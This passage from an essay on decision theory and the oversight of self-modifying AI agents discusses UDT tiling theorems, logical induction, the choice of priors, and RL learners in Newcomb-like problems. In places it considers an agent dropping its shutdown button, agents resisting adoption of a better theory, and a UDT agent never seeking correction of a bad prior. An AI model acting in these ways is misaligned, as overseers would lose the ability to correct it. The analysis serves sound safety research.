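- The agent expects at least as much from "whichever later response belongs to the best combination" as it would if it knew which response that was. Demski and colleagues call this faith in joint argmax.

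Suppose the agent considers a change that would force a particular later response. By fairness, the change is worth the same as performing its harmless twin and having that response happen anyway, so it can't be worth more than the best combination of a harmless action now and a response later. By the faith assumption, the agent expects just as much if it leaves the later response open, provided that the response is the one in the best combination. By the coordination and self-knowledge assumptions, its later self will choose that response without being forced. So some harmless action now is worth at least as much as the change.

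Under the theorem, the agent has no strict preference for changing itself, but it might still do so when it is indifferent. Fairness also removes any side benefit of a change, such as the freed memory that could lead an indifferent agent to leave out its shutdown button. The theorem applies equally to agents with good and bad goals.

Demski's follow-up, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain. In its model, any action may disrupt the agent's later computation, with a probability the agent has to estimate. This fits real machines better, because no clear boundary separates self-modification from other actions. Demski traces the paper to Scott Garrabrant's suggestion about communication between instances of a UDT agent, and regards the result as an incremental improvement (abramdemski, 2025).

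### Whether the theorem assumes omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later attempt to strengthen the UDT 1.0 theorem, lists the theorem's assumptions as a coherent prior and logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent knows everything that follows from what it believes. Demski and colleagues do not list logical omniscience as an assumption, but faith in joint argmax partly serves the same purpose. They compare this faith to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it almost violates Vinge's principle.

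Omniscience would be the wrong idealisation here because it removes the problem. A successor's behaviour follows from its code and inputs, so an omniscient agent would know what its successor will do and would not need to trust it. Likewise, an omniscient overseer could read the agent's code and list its choices. The faith assumption has a milder form of the same defect. An overseer who took the agent's place in the theorem would need to estimate the value of the agent's future choices as well as someone who knew what they were.

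The later paper tries to weaken this by arguing that if the agent underestimates its future choice by at most ε, it prefers a self-modification by at most ε, so the error doesn't grow through the proof. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the average error shrinks towards zero under further conditions on how its choices interact or how much it explores.

Even if these proofs are right, the average error can shrink to zero despite an occasional large error, and one bad self-modification may be permanent. Demski and colleagues expect that realistic theorems will have to keep some limits on self-modification, because an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is. It never reaches a time when all the consequences have occurred.

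### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Standard probability theory gives every provable claim a probability of 1, even if the proof would take a century to find. The usual defence of its rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This argument assumes a bookmaker who can see every logical consequence at once.

Logical induction, a framework that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, has a weaker requirement, which is only that nobody can exploit the reasoner easily. Here "easily" depends on how complicated the betting strategy is and how long it takes to compute. For example, a reasoner might be 70% confident that a long program will print 0 and 70% confident that it will print 1. A bookmaker could sell it a bet on each answer that pays $1 if correct, charge 70 cents per bet, and pay out at most $1 after collecting $1.40.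 This strategy is simple and quick to compute, so a logical inductor learns to avoid losing to it. But if the reasoner gives each answer 50%, a bookmaker could profit only by running the program.

A reasoner like this could be confident that its successor will choose well without working out what the successor will choose, much as people trust a calculator with a sum they haven't done. An overseer who can't run the agent's computations would want the same kind of confidence. Demski and colleagues think the framework has some of the properties their theorem requires for reasoning about oneself.

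They also explain why logical inductors don't yet support a good version of UDT. As the agent thinks, its beliefs change even when it observes nothing new, so a policy has to specify what the agent will do in each complete state of belief. But at any time, a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence describing its complete state of belief would be longer than any of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification to deal with this. The other difficulty is that UDT relies on the inductor's early beliefs, which can be almost anything.

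### A prior that nobody knows how to choose

Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a distant digit of π, where an odd digit counts as heads. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit thinks odd and even are equally likely, so it adopts the policy of paying. It then calculates that the digit is odd and pays $10 for the sake of the even case, which was never possible. If it had initially given odd a 95% chance, it would have refused, because the expected value of paying would have been 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50.

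An overseer who lets an agent adopt UDT also approves the beliefs the agent will use to judge its policies from then on. Nobody knows which mathematical facts those beliefs should already include. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* says that UDT "in some senses, does not learn", and describes a compromise in which the agent's probabilities may change somewhat without fully updating on the evidence.

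Demski and colleagues give an example of what a good compromise would do. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first sees 20 practice tosses. If all 20 land heads, the chance of another head is 21/22.

- If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those 20 heads, paying is a bad policy, worth about −$5.
- If the predictor averages over everything the agent might have seen in the practice tosses, the agent should pay, as it would with a fair coin.

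The agent should use the evidence in the first case and ignore it in the second, because the predictor does the same. Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to produce this behaviour when the agent is uncertain about mathematics.

Another approach does without a single prior. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that keeps a set of hypotheses and picks the policy with the best worst case. The agent also tracks the value of situations that its observations have ruled out, which is meant to keep its later choices consistent with its earlier plans.

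The test gave the cautious agent a choice between two slot machines. The machine that usually gave more points might also carry a small risk of losing 1,000. In runs where the danger was real, the agent typically fell about 10 points short of the best possible play, while an ordinary learner whose prior wrongly gave the danger a 1% chance fell about 610 short. When the world was almost always safe, the cautious agent fell 40 points short and the ordinary learner less than 1. Caution protects against a bad prior but lowers the score when the prior was good. Designers still have to decide which hypotheses go into the set.

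### Whether acts and policies are separate questions

The philosopher William MacAskill and others think that UDT and its rivals answer different questions. On this view, if both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, taking the extra $1,000 is the better act, even though being the kind of agent that leaves it is the better policy.

Demski disagrees. He thinks a decision problem should let us run a decision procedure in it and see how much the procedure earns. Some famous puzzles fail this test. In one, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, though smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking. But an agent that knows it follows CDT knows it would smoke with or without the lesion. Its smoking therefore isn't a sign of the lesion, and the puzzle's statistics don't apply to it. The transparent boxes pass, since anyone could run any program on them and count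 its winnings, and the programs that leave the $1,000 earn more on average.

He adds that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another, as happens when a CDT agent pays on Monday to restrain itself on Wednesday. But he concedes that UDT has a disadvantage. It can't recommend anything until somebody supplies a prior, while CDT and EDT need only the agent's present beliefs (and, for CDT, a view of what causes what).

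This dispute matters less than it seems to for most of the overseer's work. An overseer who rules on a self-modification is choosing a procedure that will face the boxes later, and all sides agree that this is the policy question. The dispute about acts matters again on Wednesday, when the overseer's staff could still step in and collect the $1,000.

### What training produces

This assumes that the agent follows some decision theory. Many agents get their decision procedures from training, which may not produce any of the three theories.

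*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate the reward from each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and correct the estimates from experience. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the open box always holds 5 points and the closed box may hold 10. The predictor knows the probability *q* that the learner takes only the closed box, and fills that box with probability *q*. Taking only the closed box then earns 10*q* points on average, and taking both earns 10*q* + 5. Taking both earns 5 points more whatever *q* is, so the learner learns to take both. It ends up with 5 points a round, though it would have earned 10 by always taking only the closed box.

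Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning it takes only actions that are best given that the learner has that policy. Always taking one box is not ratifiable. A learner that stops exploring early may still settle on taking one box, but only because it never learned what taking both would earn.

So far the learner resembles a CDT agent. But they note that this becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts each action directly with a fixed accuracy and the learner can't randomise in a way the predictor misses. At 90% accuracy with the usual prizes, taking one box earns more on average, so the same algorithm should learn to do that, as an EDT agent would. An overseer who saw the learner in only one of these versions of the problem could easily attribute the wrong decision theory to it.

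In other problems, some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted which of two cities you will be in, and you survive only if you are in the other. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that chooses whichever action currently looks best, except when it occasionally explores, can never adopt that policy, so it never converges. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, simulated learners kept switching between moves in longer and longer cycles.

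Bell and colleagues expect milder forms of these problems in ordinary life. Suppose a company tests self-driving cars by choosing at random each day whether they drive carefully or aggressively. Careful driving may do better in the test because other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. Once everyone knows the cars are always careful, drivers start cutting in front of them, and some of the benefit disappears.

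Their results don't cover learners that adjust a policy directly or build a model of the world, so they don't show what large language models will do. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, the right threshold for prizes of 10 and 1. But its designers built it to score whole policies and gave it the prizes and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. This agent shows that people can build one that chooses this way, but not whether training would produce one.

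### Whether the theory has to come first

Soares and Fallenstein believe that if people can't formally define the best decision, they are probably not ready to build systems that approximate it. The alternative, which follows from Christiano's proposal, is to keep agents subject to approval and postpone choosing a decision theory until people understand the subject better.

Postponing works for Monday's request, which all three theories favour. What the overseer needs there is reliable information about the predictor.

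It doesn't work for the predictor that copied the code on Sunday. Suppose this predictor can forecast what both the overseer and the agent will end up doing, with 90% accuracy. A CDT agent won't ask for the wider change, so the overseer has to decide on Monday whether to impose it. Imposing it loses $1,000 by causal reasoning, but by evidential reasoning, overseers who impose it can expect $799,000 more than those who don't. The overseer now faces Newcomb's problem too, and declining to take a position has the same result as following CDT.

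People who want the theory first would have to show that cases like this are common or cause large losses. They have some reason to think so, since a predictor could use a copy of an agent's code, and nobody can recall the copies once the code has leaked or its developer has published it. But the predictor also needs to foresee what the overseer will do, and overseers have no source code to copy. If it can't foresee that, imposing the change on a CDT agent probably just loses $1,000. They would also have to show that their theory can be used to decide real requests, which UDT can't do without a prior, and that a trained agent would follow the theory.

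People who would rather wait to choose a decision theory have to show that relying on approval leaves the choice open. Oesterheld's result implies that it doesn't when the overseer scores actions after seeing the payoff, because the agent's own theory then determines what it does. Waiting also requires agents that will accept a better theory later, but a CDT agent can have a reason to take a loss to avoid one, even when it shares the overseer's goals. Finally, losses in the meantime have to be small enough to bear, since adopting a better theory later won't recover money that a blackmailer has already taken.

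The strength of each case depends on how many decisions the change would affect. An overseer can approve a change that applies only to an exactly described pair of boxes without settling any general question about decision theory, and can reverse it if the predictor turns out to be unreliable. But if an agent adopts UDT for every future decision and the tiling theorem's assumptions hold, it will see no advantage in changing its procedure again, so it will not ask anyone to correct a badly chosen prior. The overseer should refuse a request for that broader change until somebody can say how to choose the prior.
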